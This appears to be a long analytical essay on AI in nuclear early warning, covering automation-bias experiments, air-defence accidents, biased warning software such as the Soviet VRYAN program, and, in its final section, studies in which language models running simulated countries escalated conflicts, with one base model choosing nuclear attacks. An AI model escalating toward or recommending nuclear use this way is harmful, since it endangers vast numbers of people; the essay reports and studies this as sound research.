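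An adversary could misjudge such a claim in either direction. If NATO believed a bluff, it might abandon Estonia because of a system that did not exist. If it dismissed a true claim, its first air strike could start a nuclear war that neither side had chosen at that moment. Lowther and McGiffin's plan carries a similar danger because it relies on telling the adversary that the American system is on, and the United States could send the same message if the system were off. For nuclear-armed states that fear such threats, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend forces that can survive a first strike, the first option that Lowther and McGiffin considered in 2019.

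## Do people over-trust machine advice?

Everyone in this debate relies on people to catch the software's mistakes, except the few strategists who would automate retaliation. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades measuring how often people catch such mistakes, mostly in aviation and medicine, and a few researchers have recently studied military tasks. People follow wrong machine advice anywhere from less than a tenth of the time to more than half, and the experiments give some idea why the rate varies so much.

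### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following a machine's wrong output, as when a warning officer reports an attack because the software indicates one, although the radar shows nothing. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer who stops checking the satellite data because no alert has sounded could miss a real launch.

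Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how correct and incorrect software alerts affect prescribing. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine dangerous for that patient. The students had no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and for the remaining three it flagged a safe medicine and missed the dangerous one. Throughout, the students could check a drug reference that would have exposed the mistake.

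| Software | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students refused the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them. Interruptions and longer patient histories made no clear difference, so overload does not seem to explain the errors.

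The two columns imply different standards of accuracy for the software. If the students had behaved the same way whatever the mix of right and wrong alerts, software that was right for only about 41% of patients would have reduced the number of dangerous medicines they missed, because they missed so many without help. But it would have had to be right for about 96% of patients to avoid increasing the number of safe medicines they refused, and even that figure depends on a small improvement that could be due to chance. Students rarely refused a safe medicine without alerts, so the software could prevent few of those errors but cause many.

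False warnings of nuclear attack may resemble the second column. Without an alert, an officer would seldom wrongly believe that an attack was under way, so software that sometimes reports one by mistake has to be very accurate to be worth having in that respect.

### When the software is nearly always right

People supervise software worse when it seldom fails. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found people made significantly more errors from over-trusting automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same problem among doctors, who are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

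People over-trust machine advice probably because checking it takes effort and rarely reveals an error. Someone who has checked five hundred alerts and found all of them correct will probably check the next one less carefully.

Better software can still reduce errors overall, even if its supervisor becomes less careful. Suppose one program is wrong in 1 case out of 10 and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so 1 case in 100 goes wrong. A better program is wrong in 1 case out of 1,000, but its supervisor has grown careless and catches only 20% of the errors, so 1 case in 1,250 goes wrong. An analyst who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 90% would have predicted 1 in 10,000. A calculation like Saltini and Pan's event tree would underestimate errors in the same way if it took the officers' success rate from trials of less reliable software.

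Nuclear warning is an extreme case because crews watch for an event that has never happened. Experience may not help much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### A survey in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied over-trust in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

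How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, measured by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

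However, switching is not the same as over-trusting, because the advice was right or wrong at random and a changed answer could be a mistake or a correction. The fall to 16% could therefore mean either better judgement or too little trust. One result supports better judgement. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches were right for those who knew least about AI, and nearly 70% for those who knew most. But few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

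### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. The first five scored rounds were easier because the features were only partly hidden, while in the last five one feature was completely hidden. In each round, participants gave an answer, received advice and then decided whether to change their answer.

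The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing and training were still under way, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough in those rounds to check the advice.

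| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The rates in the third row are about twice those in the second because the third row leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could follow wrong advice. These were about half of all rounds, so leaving them out roughly halves the denominator. The third row also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. It is the better measure of how often people go along with a machine when it is wrong, which is what matters for nuclear warning. The cadets' advantage is unlikely to be due to chance,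 because the margins of error (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public) do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, concluding that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. This probably overstates the aversion. If the AI was right in about 800 of the public's 1,592 rounds, the 718 cases in the last row would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. Presumably many of them had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that some people may have kept their answers because they trusted themselves, not because they distrusted the AI. The study is therefore good evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but it can't reliably show whether they were any better at accepting correct advice.

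The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it had not (4.6%), while testing made little difference to the comparison group. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. Some of what looks like over-trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

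Another problem is that the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people practice at spotting AI mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The second point is hard to accept when applied to university-educated people under 26.

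Other limits affect how far the result applies to nuclear command:

- The participants were cadets, not commanders, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The survey took them about 12 minutes, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong.
- Everybody answered before seeing the advice. A warning officer may see the software's verdict first, which could make it harder to form an independent view.
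- The design could not detect omission errors, because participants had no chance to change their answers without first receiving advice.
- Participants read a description of the AI's testing but did not see it succeed for months or years, so the experiment could not test the complacency that comes with a good record.

There is less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow that found some military groups trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. That is reassuring, but it concerns attitudes rather than behavior, and the medical students had also heard that they should check.

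### A simulated nuclear crisis

An undergraduate thesis tested a situation closer to a nuclear decision. In it, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises they learned whether North Korea had launched.

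One group had no AI. The other two received assessments that they believed came from a language model but that the student had manipulated. One of these groups received sensible assessments in all four early crises, while the other received one that badly exaggerated the danger. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Participants were in a similar position to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a computer's report of American missiles in 1983, except that they could launch the weapons themselves.

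In the group whose AI had been reliable, 31.4% launched (about 11 of 35 people), compared with 8.8% in the group without AI (about 3 of 34) and 9.1% in the group that had seen the AI fail (about 4 of 44). With groups this small, a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably.

The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could read. Those who launched gave the AI's interpretation more weight than their own. But the thesis did not test whether the same advice from a human expert would have been just as persuasive. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. Participants were also deciding whether to attack first, while a president under launch on warning would be responding to a reported attack. The most useful finding is that a single visible failure seemed to remove the AI's influence.

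### Patriot and Vincennes

Two accidents with air-defence systems show these errors in combat. The American Patriot system detects and identifies aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. Its maker, Raytheon, has described it as having "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. However, a crew that can only override a weapon is "on the loop" rather than in it.

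During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft, a British Tornado, as a missile that homes in on radar, and the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) blames the army's procedures as well as the crews. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, training emphasised rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given people confidence in it. In some of the 2003 friendly fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person made an error of commission by confirming the attack on a wrongly identified target. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained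 for 12 years to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Automation bias was one of several causes. A Defense Science Board (2005) task force reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon. SpaceNews reports that the task force found too much autonomy, too small a role for the operators, poor identification equipment, and no good way to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A more sceptical crew would still have lacked some of the information it needed to correct the system's errors.

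In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake. Their defence system, Aegis, had similar functions to Patriot, but the navy left more of the identification to its sailors. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people.

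Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the Vincennes case as algorithm aversion because the crew rejected a correct output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing. The two explanations call for different remedies. People who distrust a correct display need a reason to trust it, while people who misread it under stress need a clearer display or a colleague who reads it separately. If Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita are right, the case is better evidence about stress than about distrust of machines.

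An order to be more sceptical of computers might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped Flight 655. Rules for doubtful cases matter too. A 1991 navy training manual told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it had not returned the right identification signal. That rule is understandable, because a ship's captain who waits may lose the ship. A nuclear state whose submarines can retaliate later has much less reason to assume the worst.

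### How groups treat machine advice

A president confers with advisers, and a group might catch an error that one person would miss, but it might also settle on a mistake more firmly. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop where groups that included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also had an AI tool that warned the groups where bias might enter.

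Participants tended to accept AI output only when it agreed with them. One said the AI "confirmed what we were already thinking." This differs from simple over-trust and could be more dangerous in a crisis. A government that already expects an attack will see a false alarm as confirmation, and it may pay little attention to software that correctly reports no attack.

Participants also described groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. They noticed that groups deferred to whoever spoke with confidence and found it hard to reopen a question after reaching a provisional view. An adviser who quotes a precise figure from a computer may sound especially confident. Pogrebna and Paul report these observations without error rates, so the workshop helps to identify problems but cannot show how common they are or whether the bias warnings worked.

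More time does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita discuss the British Post Office, where 736 branch managers were wrongly prosecuted because the organisation relied on a faulty accounting system. The cases went on for years, and the organisation still found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were dishonest than that the software was wrong. The managers who knew otherwise had too little influence.

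Groups therefore need someone whose job is to disagree. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink in government, the British Ministry of Defence issued a handbook in 2018 that encourages anyone involved in an operation to challenge the plan and recommends bringing in independent teams to look for flaws in the plan. In a warning centre, one officer could be assigned to argue that each alert is false, using only the separate sensor reports.

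### What training and design can do

The best-supported remedy is to let people see the system fail before they depend on it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of software that helps employers select job applicants, cites earlier research in which users who encountered errors in training later checked the system more often. In the thesis, a single failure had a similar effect. Nuclear exercises could include convincing false outputs at unpredictable times, but too many would teach officers to ignore a system that is usually right.

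Telling people to be careful is much less effective. Lyell and colleagues write that efforts to make clinicians verify alerts have had limited success, and the students in their own study ignored clear instructions to check.

According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, explanations from the software can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti report that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. For a warning officer, the separate sensor reports would probably be more useful than a paragraph explaining why the software reported an attack.

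People also need to keep practising the work the machine normally does. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, did not recognise what was happening among the many warnings, and crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report concerns that years of automated flying had eroded pilots' skills. The Senate committee's draft bill would have the Pentagon check for the same loss of skill in the armed forces.

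Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design when systems change, and regular reviews of the rules for using AI systems. Kahn thinks armed forces could do this better than companies because they control training and can test systems thoroughly before use. That is plausible, but the army also controlled the training of its Patriot crews, and it taught them to trust the machine.

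### A leader with minutes to decide

The experiments apply better to warning officers than to presidents. Deciding within seconds whether an aircraft is hostile is fairly similar to judging a satellite alert before minute 4, and warning officers have military training, as the cadets did. If the West Point result carried over, they would accept a wrong verdict about one time in twelve when they could check it. They might well do so more often when they could not, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers more in the harder rounds, where they could see less.

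A president's situation is closer to those harder rounds. The president hears a summary, has seven or eight minutes at most, and cannot examine the original data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin left the harder rounds out of their error rates because participants could not know whether the advice was right. Their figures therefore do not measure how a leader would treat advice that could not be checked.

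The advice would also come from a person. In the nine-country survey, people switched their answers most often, about 24% of the time, when the adviser was a well-trained human analyst, even if they themselves had done well during practice. A general who repeats a computer's conclusion may be more persuasive than the computer would be. The president could distrust AI completely and still act on its mistake if officers who trusted it had made its output their own recommendation.

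It is hard to predict how the stakes of a nuclear decision would affect people's trust in machine advice. Earlier research summarised by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that people become warier of algorithms as decisions become more serious, and a president would have good reason to hesitate before starting a nuclear war. But the Vincennes crew misjudged correct information under stress, and participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought that leaders might act on an uncertain warning because failing to respond to a real attack seemed worse. No experiment can reproduce that fear, so survey and simulation percentages are poor predictors of what a president would do.

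The effect of past experience is more likely to carry over to nuclear decisions. A president may never have seen the warning system make a mistake. A realistic rehearsal could give a new president the same few minutes to decide as a real alert, with the software reporting an attack at high confidence and data from one sensor conflicting with the report. The president would learn afterwards that the software had been wrong.

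## How bias enters warning and assessment software

A president can learn through rehearsals to doubt the software, but rehearsals don't correct its errors. If those errors are biased, the software will keep making the same kind of mistake.

"Bias" has three meanings here. In statistics, it means error that leans one way. A program that places every missile's landing point ten kilometres too far east is biased, while one that misses equally in all directions is only imprecise. Averaging many readings reduces imprecision but not bias. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice, which a program can inherit from the people who chose its data or wrote its rules. Psychologists use the word for faults in the user's reasoning, such as automation bias. The first two kinds are in the software before anyone reads its output. They often occur together, because a designer who expects the worst of a rival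 will tend to build a program that overestimates the danger.

### From the data to the label

Test launches and space launches provide real heat signatures, but usually of one rocket at a time from a known site. Developers therefore have to simulate a nuclear attack, and someone must decide how the simulated enemy begins the attack.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015, reports that Soviet planners in the Cold War always had NATO start its surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre in Warsaw Pact exercises. A program trained on those exercises would have treated large NATO manoeuvres as evidence of attack, although no such manoeuvre had ever led to an attack. The planners may have been projecting their own methods onto NATO. As Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the Soviet Union had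 used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Bias can also enter through the choice of indicators, the signs of preparation that software counts to predict an attack days ahead. Suppose armies cancel leave in 25% of the weeks before an attack and in 20% of ordinary weeks. Cancelled leave would then raise the odds of an attack by a quarter, and ten independent indicators of the same strength would together multiply the odds by about nine. But a single exercise can lead to cancelled leave, more radio traffic and full car parks at headquarters. If the software counts these as independent evidence, it will greatly exaggerate the danger.

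Missing reports can cause the opposite error. According to the board, American analysts assessing a Soviet alert in November 1983 apparently assumed that units they knew nothing about had not raised their readiness. A programmer who fills gaps in a database with zeros makes the same assumption, and later users may not know which zeros are real observations.

A program that learns from examples needs a label for each one, such as "exercise" or "preparation for attack". Satellite photographs of aircraft on a runway don't show why the aircraft were moved, so the label records an analyst's opinion about intent. In May 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda and that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. By 1988 the agencies gave more weight to Soviet fears, and in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded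 that the fear had been genuine, though historians still disagree. Software trained on labels based on the 1984 judgment would have learned to dismiss the same behaviour, and tests against those labels would have scored it as accurate.

### Conditions unlike the training

Even good labels describe only the situations in the data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that learning systems can fail abruptly when conditions change, sometimes even when a person would consider the change irrelevant. They give the example of a model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

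Testing can make this problem worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If they adjust the software after each test, it gradually specialises in European conditions and may get worse in other places that were in its original training data. Their example is a battlefield weapon, but nuclear warning software seems at least as exposed to this problem. Its developers would probably tune it on peacetime data, because almost all real readings come from peacetime. A war would bring jamming, damaged sensors and perhaps a new type of missile at the same time.

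### The alarm threshold

Even if the software estimates the chance of an attack correctly, someone has to decide how high that chance must be before an alarm sounds.

Suppose the chance of attack is *p*, the harm from a missed attack is *M* and the harm from a false alarm is *F*. Sounding the alarm has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does harm only if there is no attack. Not sounding it has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Sounding the alarm is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

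| Judgement about costs | Threshold | If the chance of attack is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A missed attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm | 10% | Alarm |
| The two are equally bad | 50% | No alarm |
| A false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed attack | 90% | No alarm |

All three rows use the same sensors and estimate. They differ only in the judgement of how bad each kind of error would be, which data cannot settle.

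The right alarm threshold depends partly on what the alarm does. A low threshold makes sense if the alarm only wakes a duty team, because a false alarm then does little harm, but a false alarm that leads to advice to launch could start a nuclear war. The right threshold also depends on the country's forces, since a state whose submarines can retaliate later can more safely set a higher one.

An officer who sees only a red light may not know what threshold triggers it. If the light comes on when the estimated probability of an attack reaches 10%, then a light that has just come on means there is a 90% chance that there is no attack, but the officer could easily take it to mean that an attack is more likely than not.

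Developers can also accidentally apply the same judgement twice. If they penalise a missed attack nine times as heavily as a false alarm during training, the program's scores rise, and a situation with a 10% chance of attack scores 50%. If another team then takes these scores for ordinary probabilities and sets the alarm at 10% to guard against missed attacks, it will sound when the true chance of attack is only about 1.2%. Each team's choice is defensible, but together they make the system far more sensitive than either team wanted.

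Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Saying "AI"* that Palantir, an American data company, claims users can set their own alert triggers in MetaConstellation, its system for combining satellite, radar and other data. Whoever sets a trigger can see that choice, but a general who receives the alert after it has passed through several offices still needs to know what the setting was.

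### What the screen shows

A display can mislead people even when the calculations behind it are sound. For example, "93% confidence" may mean that the software estimates a 93% probability that an object is a ballistic missile. The probability that the country is under attack may be much lower, since the missile could be a test. The figure may instead mean that the software was right in 93% of its simulated trials, in which case its accuracy in a real attack depends on how well the simulations resemble one.

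People also often choose differently depending on whether they read that there is a 10% chance of attack or a 90% chance of no attack, although the two mean the same thing. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and Wood and colleagues list it among the main challenges for decision support.

The same software can generate and rank possible responses. If it ranks them by how many enemy missiles they would destroy, an immediate strike will come near the top and waiting for more evidence will come last. Ranking them by the chance of avoiding a mistaken war would roughly reverse the order. A leader with a few minutes may read only the first two or three options, so whoever chose the ranking rule helps decide which responses the leader considers.

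### VRYAN

The Soviet program VRYAN illustrates several of these problems. Its name was a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and historians often call it RYaN. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed it in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

The program compared the overall strength of the two superpowers rather than searching for missiles in flight. It used 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. It fixed American strength at 100. The experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe with a score of 60, preferably 70, and dangerously inferior below 40. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, reportedly received results once a month. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

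The designers reportedly chose data based on the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, which was fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons. The KGB's analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it became much stronger.

The program may have measured Soviet weakness fairly well. American analysts later ran similar simulations and found that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its plans required. The error lay in the assumption that American superiority would lead to an American attack. Nothing in the database could test that assumption, so a more accurate count of missiles or factories would not have corrected it.

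The score also looked more precise than it was. Cutting the total for Soviet strength by about 11% would have lowered the score from 45 to the critical 40, and no objective method existed for setting 40,000 weights that accurately. The board suspected that a numerical score appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan or tied the program to military operations.

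### How selective reports fed the program

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. VRYAN also became the name of a worldwide search for signs of attack. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

According to Miles, the signs on the KGB's list included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Many of these also happen in peacetime. An analyst could not have interpreted a full car park without knowing how often it was full in an ordinary month.

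This affected the data from the London station, where most officers doubted that an attack was coming but sent whatever matched the list. The board reports that in March 1984 Moscow singled out a story about a local blood-donor campaign for praise. That month the station also took an item about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports usually left out their sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that the item came from the press.

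If officers forward every suspicious sign and leave out the innocent explanations, then whatever NATO does, their reports will suggest that war is coming, and more reports will only make the case look stronger. The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further.

### How far VRYAN contributed to the 1983 war scare

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Crews moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and ordinary flights stopped for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board believed that some Soviet leaders feared an attack under cover of the exercise, though it found it hard to judge how afraid they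 were. It concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", and it considered VRYAN an important part of the episode.

Miles disagrees, citing documents from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and other former Warsaw Pact states in which RYaN appears as an unfinished research project. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The final list of 292 indicators was not ready until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, thought the project a waste of time. Miles also argues that the story of a near-war rests mainly on one source, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

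Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds this persuasive and names five other scholars who reject the near-war account. Torigian also warns against using American archives to establish what Soviet leaders thought. This is a serious problem for the board's report, which relied on American records and interviews with American and British officials. But Miles cannot show everything Moscow knew or feared either, because most KGB files remain closed.

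The National Security Archive, which campaigned for the report's release, disagrees, saying that the report (National Security Archive, 2015) showed the war scare to be real. The National Security Archive (2013) found several new elements in Able Archer, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers in 170 flights under radio silence, although some scholars consider the exercise too routine to have caused alarm. The Archive says Soviet leaders were both afraid and making propaganda.

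The board's 1979 date and Miles's evidence from 1983 may refer to different parts of the project. The KGB could have had a working program for comparing national strength while it was still designing one to interpret signs of attack. The sources do not confirm this, but it would explain why one account describes a monthly score and the other an unfinished list of indicators.

On present evidence, the software seems unlikely to have caused the alert. Soviet commanders had other reasons for concern, including the coming deployment of American missiles in Europe and their habit of imagining that NATO would attack under cover of an exercise. The London reports that best illustrate the cycle also date from March 1984, four months after Able Archer. VRYAN is good evidence of how bias can enter a warning system, but much weaker evidence that a computer nearly started a nuclear war.

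### When two warning systems watch each other

A state that fears an attack usually takes precautions, and its rival may count those precautions as preparations for an attack. In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a list of worrying Soviet activities that included civil defence measures and tighter travel restrictions on Westerners. The KGB's list of warning signs in the West included checks on fallout shelters and tighter travel restrictions on Warsaw Pact diplomats.

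A false reading becomes more dangerous when each state answers a rise in the other's alert level with a larger rise of its own. Suppose a false reading leads one state to raise its alert level by 10 points. If each state answers with half of any rise it sees, the rival goes up by 5 and the first state by another 2.5. The rises keep shrinking, and the two states settle about 13 and 7 points above where they began. If each state instead answers with 1.2 times the rise it sees, the steps are 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3, and they keep growing until one state refuses to respond. After the first step, both systems detect real alert measures but misidentify the reason for them.

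Miles recounts that in November 1983 Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. The board thought this was right but noted that the officers in charge had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet behaviour might mean. Software that recommended an alert level from Soviet readiness alone could easily have recommended raising American readiness.

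Warning software could allow for this effect if it also received data on its own side's exercises, flights and alerts. An analyst could then check whether the rival had moved first or was responding. The board found that many American officials could not match their own forces' secret activity with Soviet reactions to it. Better software would not solve that unless commanders shared information about their operations with the people who run the warning system.

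The loop would matter more if software connected warning directly to military planning. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle, in which a new warning can change target priorities and how forces are managed. If the rival detects those changes, its own warning software could report them as new activity.

### What can reduce the bias

A reviewer can read a hand-written rule and dispute it, but mostly has to infer a trained program's rules from how the program behaves in tests.

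A red team, a group whose job is to make a system fail, can look for such rules. It might feed the software data from an unusually large exercise to see whether it reports an attack, or remove one indicator at a time to find out which ones drive the result. These tests would probably have exposed the weakness of the blood-drive indicator. But red teams find only the failures they think of, and their work helps only if their superiors listen. Two KGB officers in London told their chief that Moscow was wrong to believe the United States was preparing for war, but the station went on sending reports.

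Data from truly independent sources can help. Two teams could build separate simulations from different assumptions about how an attack would begin, and any disagreement between the programs would show which conclusions depended on those assumptions. Simply adding sources is less useful. Czechoslovak and East German intelligence also collected for VRYAN, but they followed the KGB's requirements, so their reports could seem to confirm Moscow's fears while repeating its original selection of evidence.

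Software can also report its uncertainty, usually by giving a range, such as a 5% to 40% chance of attack, instead of a single figure. The range covers only the sources of uncertainty that the designers included. Ten programs trained on the same mistaken simulation may give similar estimates and produce a narrow range around a wrong answer.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that human analysts set out each major explanation of the evidence, give it a rough probability, and state the danger of wrongly rejecting it. This format would suit software too. An analyst in 1984 might have put the chance that the Soviet alert reflected genuine fear at only 20%, but warned that ignoring this possibility could lead to provocative exercises and perhaps war. The format separates the probability estimate from the judgement about how harmful an error would be, whereas an alarm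 threshold combines them. It also takes longer to read than a red light, so it is better suited to a crisis lasting days than to the minutes after a satellite detection.

Testing on rare events is the hardest remedy to carry out. If software detects all 59 of 59 simulated attacks chosen at random, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 95% of attacks from the same simulation. Such tests help compare two programs or find a fault, but they don't give the same assurance about a real attack. Testers can vary the number of missiles, jam some of the radars and add decoys, but they still have to guess what an enemy would do. An enemy that learned how they tested the software could also plan an attack unlike any of the tests.

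## How language models behave as crisis advisers

A language model is even harder to test than warning software, because its answer depends partly on how somebody words the question. Two officers who give the same model the same reports but word their questions differently may get different assessments.

There is no public evidence that any state has let a language model advise its leaders on nuclear use. The models matter here because staffs already use them for intelligence and planning. Elbaum and Panter (2025) write in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that American national security organizations have begun using business versions of products such as ChatGPT. They imagine an officer at US European Command giving a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter Moscow. Wood and colleagues note that companies also advertise language models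 for drafting military briefings and reports.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces and use AI to help interpret the data. One of the strategy's five priorities is to include nuclear command, control and communications in this network. A model's summary could therefore reach a president in somebody else's briefing, as Shanahan fears.

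### How often models recommend or choose nuclear weapons

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model running each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, running each one ten times in each of three opening situations.

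All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none showed a clear de-escalation over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up at most about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. They made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, which justified one attack with "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

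These models are now several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and that better reasoning did not remove it.

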